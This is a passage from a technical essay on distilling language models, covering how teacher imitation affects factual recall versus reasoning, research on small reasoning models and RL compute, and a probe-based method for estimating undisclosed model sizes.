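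Ordinary training keeps raising the probability the student gives the right answer until it reaches 1, while the imitation loss raises it only until it matches the teacher's.

Suppose the student gives a rare fact 2% and the teacher gives it 6%. Ordinary training pushes the student toward the fact with a strength of 0.98. With α = 0.5, the mixed loss pushes with 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51, about half as much. The push weakens further when the student knows the fact better than the teacher. If the student gives it 20%, the imitation term becomes negative, and the total falls to 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33, against 0.80 for ordinary training. The reduction is much smaller for a step in a calculation. If the student gives the right token 40% and the teacher gives it 95%, the mixed loss pushes with 0.575 and ordinary training with 0.60. In exchange for the weaker push, the student also learns from the teacher's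 probabilities for the other tokens. With the actual temperature setting, He and colleagues calculated that the signal for the facts with the highest entropy fell to about half that of ordinary training.

This explains why the stage of training matters. A student that starts from random parameters has to learn every fact, and imitation helps it learn the thousands of common ones that the teacher predicts with near certainty. After pretraining, the distilled student did better than the ordinary one on the two groups of facts with the lowest entropy, but not on the others. A student that has already been trained on 4 trillion tokens has learned most of the common facts. The facts it still has to learn are mainly those the teacher predicts with the least certainty, so imitation helps it less and has greater drawbacks.

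### A method that avoids most of the loss

If the explanation is right, students should learn facts better when the teacher supervises only the tokens it can predict confidently. He and colleagues tested this with a method they call Switch Distillation. In each batch of text, the student uses the reversed loss to imitate the teacher on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest, and trains normally on the other 80%.

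With the 7B teacher, this raised the score on GSM8K to 69.7%, higher than with any of the standard methods, and the average over the six reasoning tests to 44.7%, against 26.1% for ordinary training. Average recall was 29.3%, one point below the ordinary student's but higher than with the standard methods. The one-point deficit seems to arise because the method gives the two groups of tokens equal total weight, so each imitated token counts four times as much as an ordinary one. Weighting all tokens equally raised recall by about a point, which made up the deficit. Reasoning fell by 5.4 points but remained far above the ordinary student's. A developer can therefore distill a large gain in reasoning without any measurable loss of recall, and the student's factual knowledge would then show no trace of the teacher.

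Even with the standard method, post-training closed the gap in recall between the distilled students and the ordinary one. He and colleagues put every student through the same four stages: imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and two rounds of RL. The ordinary student's average recall fell from 30.3% to 27.5%. The student distilled from the 7B teacher ended at 27.4% and the one distilled from the 13B teacher at 28.4%. The gap closed partly because the ordinary student forgot more, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify. All the students might have forgotten more if the researchers hadn't lowered the learning rate in the first stage, where they had noticed that most of the forgetting happened.

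The gain in reasoning shrank but persisted. The student distilled from the 7B teacher finished 9 points ahead of the ordinary student on GSM8K. Since companies release models only after post-training, outsiders would be testing them after the recall gap had closed but while the reasoning gap remained.

Standard distillation also let the student match the ordinary student's final reasoning average with about a fifth of the training compute, not counting the teacher's own training. The ordinary run took 60 billion tokens of mid-training and about 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual formula. The distilled run needed only about 5 billion tokens to reach the same average. Each token took about two and a half times as much compute because the 7-billion-parameter teacher also ran a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter.

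### Learning from written answers

Outsiders seldom get a teacher's probabilities, so most of the distillation in the current disputes would have used written answers. A student trained on written answers uses the ordinary next-token loss and learns each token at full strength, so the halved signal doesn't arise. The number of facts in the answers limits how many the student can learn from them.

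The alleged campaigns look far too small to have transferred much factual knowledge. The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would contain 23 billion tokens at a thousand tokens each, less than a tenth of a percent of a 36-trillion-token pretraining run. If a student needed 100 exposures to each fact, teaching it 100 million facts at 20 tokens per statement would take 200 billion tokens. The teacher would also make mistakes on the rarest facts. If it spread its probability over dozens of possible surnames for a person, it would still have to write one of them, and the student would learn a wrong name as thoroughly as a right one.

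A model can learn to reason from far fewer examples. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions to mathematics and coding problems written by DeepSeek-R1. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Changing fewer than 5% of the parameters gave similar results. Earlier work had found that such limited updates do poorly when a task requires new knowledge, so Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning how to work through problems and few new facts.

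To find out which part of the solutions mattered, the researchers trained the same student on several altered versions of 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ, another reasoning model. The student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3% after training on the intact solutions. It still averaged 63.1% after training on solutions with wrong final answers. It averaged 62.0% when the researchers replaced 70% of the digits with random ones, which fills the text with statements like "1 + 1 = 3", and 63.0% when they removed every sentence with words such as "wait" or "but".

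Changing the order and connection of the steps lowered the score far more. When Li and colleagues shuffled all the steps of each solution, the score was 56.1%, no better than before training. When they replaced the steps with steps from other correct solutions, it fell to 44.5%. They concluded that the student learns the structure of the demonstration, meaning how one step leads to the next and when to go back and check, and that the content of each step matters little. This is true only up to a point, because replacing all of the digits reduced the score to 2.7%.

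The study also included a few tests outside mathematics and code. The student scored 74.1% on MMLU before fine-tuning and between 73.0% and 79.8% afterward. That suggests that learning to reason from a teacher neither erases nor adds much general knowledge, but MMLU is multiple-choice, and the researchers did not test whether the student could recall facts without answer options.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They proposed the Behavioral Hypothesis, that a student benefits from a teacher's long solutions mainly by picking up habits of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through, which it applies to knowledge it already has. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They trained four student models,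 with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either the correct or the incorrect solutions.

On average, students trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. For example, one student with 4 billion parameters rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with correct solutions and to 43.2% with incorrect ones. On science, coding and general reasoning tests, the two groups scored within about a point of each other on average. The students trained on incorrect solutions also improved on the training problems themselves, where a student that was memorizing the content would have repeated the wrong answers and scored worse.

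Yu and colleagues ran two more experiments relevant to whether students needed new knowledge to improve. In the first, they held the total number of solutions fixed, and students trained on 500 problems with many solutions each improved about as much as students trained on 16,000 problems with a few each. In the second, they trained two larger students, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, only on problems that each could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. These students improved about as much as students trained on a random selection of problems. Since they could already solve their training problems, their gains can hardly have come from learning the answers.

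However, the incorrect solutions were often nearly correct. The teacher was competent, and many of its failures came from an arithmetic slip or a wrong starting index in an otherwise sound derivation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies to such local errors and might not hold for solutions whose reasoning breaks down completely. Their teachers were also small by current standards.

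### Disagreement about new knowledge

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) agrees that a student can learn reasoning patterns without new knowledge but argues that patterns alone do not let it solve harder problems. The paper distinguishes accuracy, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from capability, which it measures by whether at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. A model that solves easy problems more reliably gains accuracy but not capability.

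Kim and colleagues' student was a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek made one distilled version, reportedly by training the student on 800,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues made another by training the student on a stronger model's answers, using only questions the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that such questions should introduce no knowledge the student lacked, so the training would pass on only patterns of reasoning.

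This version's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 60% to 68%, but with many attempts per question it lost its advantage over the original and did worse on some of the hardest problems. It failed every attempt at 7 of the 18 questions that the original had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's version improved at every level of difficulty. On competition problems from 2025, it solved 70.0% within 256 attempts. The original solved 56.7%, and did no better with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends what a student can do only if it brings new knowledge.

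The two studies disagree less about average accuracy than their conclusions suggest, since both found that students improve by studying problems they can already solve. Yu and colleagues averaged accuracy over 16 attempts, which would not show whether the hardest problems had become any easier to solve at least once. Their experiment therefore cannot refute the claim that new problems need new knowledge. Kim and colleagues did not isolate the effect of knowledge. They trained their own version on at most 30,000 answers from a different teacher, while DeepSeek trained its version on 800,000. More practice, harder problems or a better teacher could each explain why DeepSeek's version improved more.

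Neither study tested knowledge of long-tail facts. Kim and colleagues use "domain knowledge" to mean mathematical knowledge, such as a theorem or technique that the student had not mastered. So even if they are right, distilling mathematics could teach a student more mathematics without improving its memory for obscure people and places.

A third study, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence of how much of a distilled student's writing comes from its teacher and how much from its own earlier training. For each sentence in solutions written by distilled models, the researchers calculated how likely the teacher, the original student (before distillation) and the distilled student each were to write it at that point. They attributed a sentence to the teacher when the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. If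 the teacher and original student gave it about the same probability but the distilled student's was different, usually higher, they classed it as an existing habit that distillation had strengthened.

On average, more than 70% of the sentences were of one of these two kinds. Sentences from the teacher were most common at the beginning of a solution, where the model analyzes the problem and plans its approach, while strengthened habits were more common later on. In LIMO-v2, the largest distilled model in the study, strengthened habits appeared more often in correct solutions, but in two smaller models they appeared more often in incorrect ones. These results partly support Yu and colleagues, since much of what distillation brought out was already in the student. They also show that some of the student's reasoning came from the teacher, and that bringing out old habits is not always an improvement.

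### Comparing a student with its teacher and with its equals

A distilled student usually recalls much less than its teacher, at least partly because it is usually smaller and would recall less however its developer had trained it. To measure the effect of distillation itself, one has to compare the student with a model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher, and this comparison leads to a very different conclusion about recall.

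In He and colleagues' results, distilled students recalled fewer facts than a larger teacher, but almost as many as an ordinary student of the same size. One of the two larger teachers scored 75.8% on TriviaQA, 38.1% on Natural Questions and 10.6% on SimpleQA, an average of 41.5%. After mid-training, the students distilled from the 7B and 13B teachers both averaged 29.0%, about 12 points less. The ordinary student averaged 30.3%, so about 11 of the 12 points would have been there without distillation, most likely because of size. Before mid-training, the 1B student already matched the 1B teacher on factual recall, though it was far behind in reasoning. An effect of size also fits the results of Calderon and colleagues, in which the share of facts that Gemma models had failed to store fell steeply as the models grew.

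If Kimi K3 recalled fewer obscure facts than Fable, that would be evidence that K3 was smaller or had trained on less text. This gap would be just as likely if Moonshot had never collected any answers from Anthropic. If K3 recalled as many facts as Fable, that would suggest Moonshot had done its own large-scale pretraining, since written answers on coding and tool use could not have supplied that many facts. Moonshot could still have distilled K3's reasoning afterwards.

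A comparison with an equal-sized model trained without a teacher could in principle isolate the teacher's effect, but the effect on recall was only one to two points in mid-training and had disappeared or reversed after post-training. By the BLOOM figures, doubling the training tokens would change recall by about three points. Outsiders also usually have to estimate a commercial model's size from its answers to obscure questions, with a margin far wider than one or two points. A commercial model also has no counterpart that its developer trained on the same text without a teacher. The nearest substitute is another company's model of similar size, which will differ in its training text, its number of training tokens, and how readily the company trained it to say it does not know.

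The difference in reasoning is much easier to detect, at 17 points on GSM8K after mid-training and 9 after post-training. Reasoning that is unusually strong for a model's size, which even very small models can show, is therefore evidence that the developer gave it some additional training, but it doesn't show whether that training used a teacher. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, RL alone raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 14 points. They also trained a copy of the original model on the RL version's answers. The copy solved 74.2% of the test problems and the RL version 74.8%, so an investigator could not tell from their scores which had learned from the other.

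## How little capacity reasoning needs

The student models in these experiments reasoned better after distillation but stayed far behind the leading models. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, released in June 2026 by a team at the Chinese company Sina Weibo, that has 3 billion parameters and does about as well on competition mathematics as models with hundreds of billions. If so few parameters are enough, strong reasoning is almost no evidence of a model's size, though it might still be evidence that the model had a teacher.

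### A small model with two kinds of teacher

Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open base model from Alibaba, and used only post-training. They collected mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and rewrote them into many new ones. Several unnamed "strong teacher models" solved each new problem repeatedly, and the most common answer became the label. The team then trained the 3B model to imitate the teachers' complete step-by-step solutions, often several different ones for the same problem. Training made five passes through the whole collection, then two more through a harder subset containing only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the team's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

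RL came next, first on mathematics, then code, then science. Training gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, since it learns little from problems it always or never solves. A further round on mathematics slightly favored shorter correct solutions.

The third stage was self-distillation. The researchers saved copies of the model after the mathematics, code and science rounds and had them write solutions. They kept the correct solutions, preferring those to which the student still gave a low probability, and trained a single model on the mixture to combine the skills from the separate rounds. The copies that served as teachers were the developer's own models and were no larger than the student. A last round of RL trained the model to follow instructions.

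The table compares the result with other models that Xu and colleagues list. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
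| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker came within about two points of DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME, IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems graded automatically by running the code). DeepSeek V3.2 has 224 times as many parameters, though it uses only a fraction of them on each token. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, VibeThinker trailed DeepSeek V3.2 by 12 points and Kimi K2.5 by 17.

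### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain this profile with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that solving a problem with a checkable answer takes a few general operations, such as searching for an approach, keeping to the constraints, noticing errors and combining steps, and that training can compress these into a small core. Facts and specialist concepts don't compress this way, so a model needs more parameters to cover more of them. The hypothesis applies to capacity the same argument used to infer a model's origin from its profile.

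Experiments on invented biographies give good support to the part about knowledge. In them, the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its parameters. The GPQA-Diamond scores add little support, because a model can reason its way to some of the answers and the questions test expert understanding more than memory for obscure names. Scores in the report's own comparison also don't follow size closely. Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2%, while GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, scored 75.0%. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion, scored 81.9%, and LongCat Flash, with 560 billion, scored 81.5%.

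The comparison with Qwen3.5-4B fits the hypothesis least well. That model has only a billion more parameters than VibeThinker, yet it scored 6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 28 points lower on IMO-AnswerBench. Much of this difference probably comes from what each developer chose to train on. VibeThinker began as a coding model and was then trained mainly on mathematics and code. Testing whether its size limits its knowledge would require questions that a model must answer from memory, without options to choose from, and Xu and colleagues reported no such test.

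One of their results is consistent with a limit on the model's knowledge. In a procedure that uses more computing time per question, the model makes 32 attempts, picks out five important claims from each, checks them, and gives less weight to attempts whose claims fail. An attempt with four sound claims out of five gets 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the weight of one with five. This procedure raised the IMO-AnswerBench score by 4.2 points and the score on another mathematics competition by 6.1, but GPQA-Diamond by only 2.7. Extra checking can repair a faulty derivation more easily than it can supply a missing fact. The differences are small, though, and some of the competition scores were already near their ceiling.

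The claim about reasoning depends on whether the mathematics and coding scores are genuine. Xu and colleagues removed training samples that shared runs of words with the tests. This would catch copied problems but not reworded ones, and they made new problems by rewording old ones. The 2026 AIME took place months before they released the model, so its date doesn't rule out contamination either. Their best evidence against contamination comes from LeetCode programming contests from April 25 to May 31, 2026. VibeThinker passed all the hidden tests in 123 of 128 first submissions (96.1%), against 95.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 90.6% for Kimi K2.5. Close copies of such recent problems are unlikely to have been in the training data. But the contests contained only 32 problems, each attempted four times, and there was no equally recent test for mathematics.

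The choice of tests also favored the model. Nearly all of them are short, self-contained problems with a checkable answer, the kind its RL rewarded it for solving. On OJBench, a harder set of competitive programming problems, it scored 38.6%, against 48.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 54.7% for Kimi K2.5. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that, according to the model card, the developers didn't train the model for tool calling or agentic programming. Raschka also notes that the scores of rival models came from their own reports and public leaderboards, without a shared test setup, so gaps of one or two points are meaningless.

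None of this comes close to explaining why VibeThinker scored 48 points more on IMO-AnswerBench than SmolLM3, a model of the same size. Three billion parameters appear to be enough for very strong reasoning on self-contained problems, but this is less clear for harder programming or long tasks with tools. Raschka observes that the VibeThinker report gives neither the total computing time nor a controlled test of every stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the unnamed teachers and how much from RL.

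### Training 13 parameters

VibeThinker's developers could change all 3 billion of its parameters in post-training. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* how few parameters a developer could change and still improve a model's reasoning.

They used a variant of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to add to it. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA for a model of 8 billion parameters has about 3 million trainable numbers. The new method, TinyLoRA, builds the correction from fixed parts:

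corrected matrix = W + U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) × Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns in W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, and groups of matrices share v's. The correction can therefore do little more than recombine patterns the model already has.

Morris and Mireshghallah's team applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, using RL on the school word problems of GSM8K. The model's accuracy was 76% before training. Training a single number added about 4 points, training 13 raised accuracy to 91%, within five points of what training all the parameters achieved, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

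Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. In the experiments on invented people, the attributes of one person took 47.6 bits, so an update of this size could hold about four people's biographies, but not the methods of arithmetic and algebra. The researchers suggest that the model already stored the knowledge it needed and that training only changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. That fits the results of Yu and colleagues, whose students improved by learning working habits from solutions with wrong answers.

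The size of the effect is less certain than the headline result suggests. A second experiment, which trained on harder problems, used a baseline from another study, in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 numbers raised that score by less than 4 points. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so about two-thirds of the gain needed almost no capacity.

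The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had less skill to bring out, and training 16 numbers gave only 29% of the gain from training every parameter. Meta's Llama 3 models needed updates roughly ten times larger than the Qwen models did to reach the same performance. The researchers mention that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems, in which case the 13 numbers partly brought out familiarity with this type of question. They also limit their conclusions to mathematics. The experiment shows that a pretrained model needs very little change to reason better, but it doesn't measure how much of the original 7.6 billion parameters the reasoning itself occupies.

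### RL and supervised training

Training the same 13 parameters on written solutions helped much less than training them with RL. Supervised training raised GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 83%, while RL raised it to 91%. Increasing the number of trained parameters to 120 added only one point to the supervised result. Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

The researchers' explanation is that the two methods differ in how much information the model has to absorb. A model that imitates a written solution has to predict every token, including the names in the story and the author's phrasing, with no signal for which tokens matter. In RL the model writes the text itself, and the only outside information is whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. The GSM8K run made four attempts at each of about 7,500 problems and repeated this three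 times, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Over many attempts, whatever helps the model succeed accumulates, and the rest averages out.

This doesn't mean that distillation needs a large student. A million parameters is about 0.01% of the model, and the supervised runs used ready-made answers, which may be harder to learn from than text closer to the model's own style. VibeThinker, which has 3 billion parameters in total, learned from its teachers' solutions.

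A developer can therefore get strong reasoning in a small model by imitating a teacher, by running its own RL, or by combining the two, as Sina Weibo did. Distillation mostly leaves factual recall near the level set by model size and pretraining, so all three routes can produce strong reasoning with narrow knowledge. Some of the improvement in reasoning also needs only a very small RL run, so a high mathematics score doesn't by itself show that a developer used a lot of compute.

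### How much compute developers spend on RL

This profile would reveal a large RL run less than any other kind of hidden compute. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token it predicts. In RL, a model might generate a million tokens on a long programming task and get back only a pass or fail, which is one bit of information. That bit helps the model choose better approaches but can't teach it a fact such as who designed a particular lighthouse. RL might still help a model retrieve facts it has already stored, as reasoning before the answer did in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

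Until recently, such a run would have barely changed a developer's total. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from October 2025, puts the training cost of the first reasoning models at about 1.01 times that of their base models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI found that new reasoning techniques, from about September 2024, let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training might need only $20 million of pretraining with the same post-training budget. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model, and that GPT-5 had therefore probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5.

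Post-training compute then grew quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up with pretraining in eight months, so Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that OpenAI had used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that major gains were coming from more RL compute.

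Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in reasoning, according to figures that the laboratories published in late 2026. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting unseen text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it doesn't depend on the RL stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The index draws on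 tests run in different configurations, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

The clearest public figure for the share of compute comes from the coding company Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went to additional training and RL. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot. The 85% includes further pretraining on code, and Cursor doesn't give the RL share separately. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, an earlier model built from the same base.

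A developer that declared 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and then trained further in Cursor's proportions would have used about 6.7 × 10²⁵ in total. Public information gives only a rough upper limit for the leading laboratories. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though the strongest models may have taken more. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this figure includes RL. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming as hard to afford as pretraining was in early 2023.

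Outsiders have a harder time estimating compute for RL than for pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on RL scaling thin and argues that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, so a given gain in reasoning takes less compute than it did two years ago. Chip time also converts to compute differently. When Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in RL and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, an RL run would perform half as many operations as a pretraining run that used the same cluster for the same length of time.

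RL results also depend on the base model. While developing Composer 2, Cursor found that lowering the pretraining loss reliably improved the agent that RL produced, so it continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on code before starting RL. A developer with a lot of hidden compute would therefore have reason to spend some of it on pretraining too. If the extra pretraining were mostly code, as Cursor's was, it would probably teach the model little about obscure people and places.

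## Estimating a model's size from the obscure facts it knows

Recall of obscure facts should be better evidence of a model's size than reasoning skill, since even a very small model can reason well. An investigator needs to know the size before calling a model's knowledge narrow, because recall that is ordinary for a model with 30 billion parameters would be poor for one with 300 billion. Developers of open models publish their parameter counts, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their leading models secret. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP), Bojie Li of Pine AI estimates these undisclosed sizes from models' answers to 1,400 factual questions.

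### Building the test

The easiest questions are about facts such as the capital of Norway. One of the hardest is which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into (the Soyana). Li first had GPT-5 write questions at several levels of difficulty, but about 82% of them were easy, whatever level he asked for. A model can't write a question about a fact it doesn't know. Li took most of the harder questions from databases. The final set includes 401 questions from GPT-5, 557 from Wikidata about things such as founding years, film directors and the mouths of rivers, and 345 from records of computer science publications. Li wrote the remaining 97 by hand or kept them from earlier versions.

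The questions from publication records ask for a researcher's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Li added the second part because a model could correctly guess a popular field, such as computer architecture, without knowing anything about the researcher. A correct field alone earns half a mark. He left out machine learning specialists because models tend to know even minor figures in that field.

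Li graded each question's difficulty using six reference models. In order of size, they are four of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 7.6, 32 and 235 billion parameters, then Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed. A question's grade is the position in this list of the first model to answer it correctly, and questions that none of them answers correctly are grade seven. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a larger reference model got them wrong when a smaller one got them right, which he took as a sign of ambiguity.

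Each model then answers every question once, and Gemini 3 Flash marks the answers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero. The overall score is the average of the seven grade averages, so each grade counts equally. GPT-5.5, for example, got at least 95% in each of the first five grades, 67% in grade six and 20% in grade seven, for an overall score of 82.6%.

### From a score to a parameter count

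Li calibrated the test on 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores lie close to a straight line on a graph against the logarithm of size:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the parameter count in billions, and the score runs from 0 to 1. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. To estimate an unknown size, one solves the equation for N:

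N = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5's score of 0.826 gives 10^3.67, or about 4,700 billion parameters.

Size explains 91% of the variation in the scores of the 93 models (an R² of 0.910). To test the line on new models, Li removed one model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the removed model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the estimates within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% band runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2.

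The band is wide because the line is nearly flat, so a small difference in score produces a large difference in estimated size. One extra point, or about 13 more correct answers, raises the estimate by 16%, and five extra points double it.

For a model of known size, the useful number is the residual, which is its score minus the score expected for its size. A model with 100 billion parameters should score about 56%. A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to about 8 points, so a residual of 5 points in either direction is unremarkable. The scatter around Li's line would therefore hide the one or two points of recall that He and colleagues' student models lost to mid-training distillation on other tests, as well as the three or so points that doubling the training tokens might add.

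The line also doesn't directly measure training compute. Among sparse models, the total parameter count predicts the IKP score better than the active count does (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), but compute depends on the active count. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. If its developer had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the usual formula would give about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who knew only the total size and assumed the model was dense would get 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk.

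Li also tested 30 models with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the scores of 18 models, and the average change was a gain of 2.3 points. It helped most in grades three and four and not at all in grade seven. This agrees with what Calderon and colleagues found for Wikipedia facts.

### Reasoning scores rise at fixed size, and recall scores barely do

Under the proposed Densing Law, language models' capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. On general benchmarks such as MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Some people have concluded that size no longer matters much. Li tested whether the law holds for factual knowledge.

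He took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted their IKP scores to both size and release date. Among these models, a doubling in size corresponded to about 4.5 points. If the Densing Law applied to facts, models of a given size would gain 4.5 points every three and a half months, or about 15 a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, or about 1.6 a year.

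Li then repeated the analysis for four common benchmarks, using scores published by developers. The table shows how much the average score rose each month among models of the same size, and how well size alone predicts the score.

| Test | Open models compared | Rise per month at fixed size (points) | R² with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 0.520 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 | 0.689 |
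| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 0.705 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 | 0.904 |
| IKP | 93 | 0.09 | 0.910 |

Scores on GPQA-Diamond rose by about 2 points a month, while those on SimpleQA hardly changed. The SimpleQA result is weak evidence by itself, because ten models are too few to reveal a modest trend. The GPQA trend can't continue for long, since at that rate scores that began at the 25% expected from guessing would reach 100% in about three years. Still, the difference between the two kinds of test is far larger than these weaknesses could explain.

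This result refutes the Densing Law only for the recall of obscure facts. Li's own figures support the law for reasoning, and its proponents had never based it on tests of obscure facts. Recall may still have improved, since the 95% confidence interval for the monthly gain runs from −0.04 to 0.33 points. At the upper end, three years of progress would add 12 points, and each year would improve recall about as much as nearly doubling a model's size. The Densing Law requires each year's progress to match almost an elevenfold increase in size. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.20 points a month and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

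Li attributes the flat trend to a physical limit on compressing facts. Developers may also have had little reason to teach small models more rare facts, since customers can attach a search engine. The data are consistent with both explanations. In either case, a high IKP score is better evidence of a large model than of a long training run, because recall at a given size barely rose over these years even though developers probably trained on increasing amounts of text per parameter.

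The upward drift in reasoning scores can mislead anyone who infers a model's origin from its profile. If two companies released 30-billion-parameter models 18 months apart, these trends suggest the newer one would score about 36 points higher on GPQA-Diamond but only about 2 points higher on IKP. Compared with the older model, it would have the profile that supposedly points to distillation, merely because it was newer. An investigator therefore has to compare a suspected model with others released at about the same time. Even then, if most developers now distill to some extent, a distilled model will look normal for its year.

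The same drift undermines the GPQA-Diamond scores that VibeThinker's developers offered as evidence about knowledge. Models of the same size gain 24 points a year on that benchmark, so it mostly measures something other than knowledge.

### The argument over 9.7 trillion parameters

The first version of IKP appeared in April 2026 and drew wide attention on Twitter, largely because it estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. That estimate was made with the model reasoning before it answered, and the estimate without reasoning was 8.8 trillion. Two outside researchers then reran Li's code and posted a critique on the forum LessWrong, describing two important problems they had found.

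One problem was that the scoring code didn't match the paper. The first version took off a point for every wrong answer to discourage guessing, so a model that guessed at hard questions could finish a grade with a negative score. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero, a practice called flooring.

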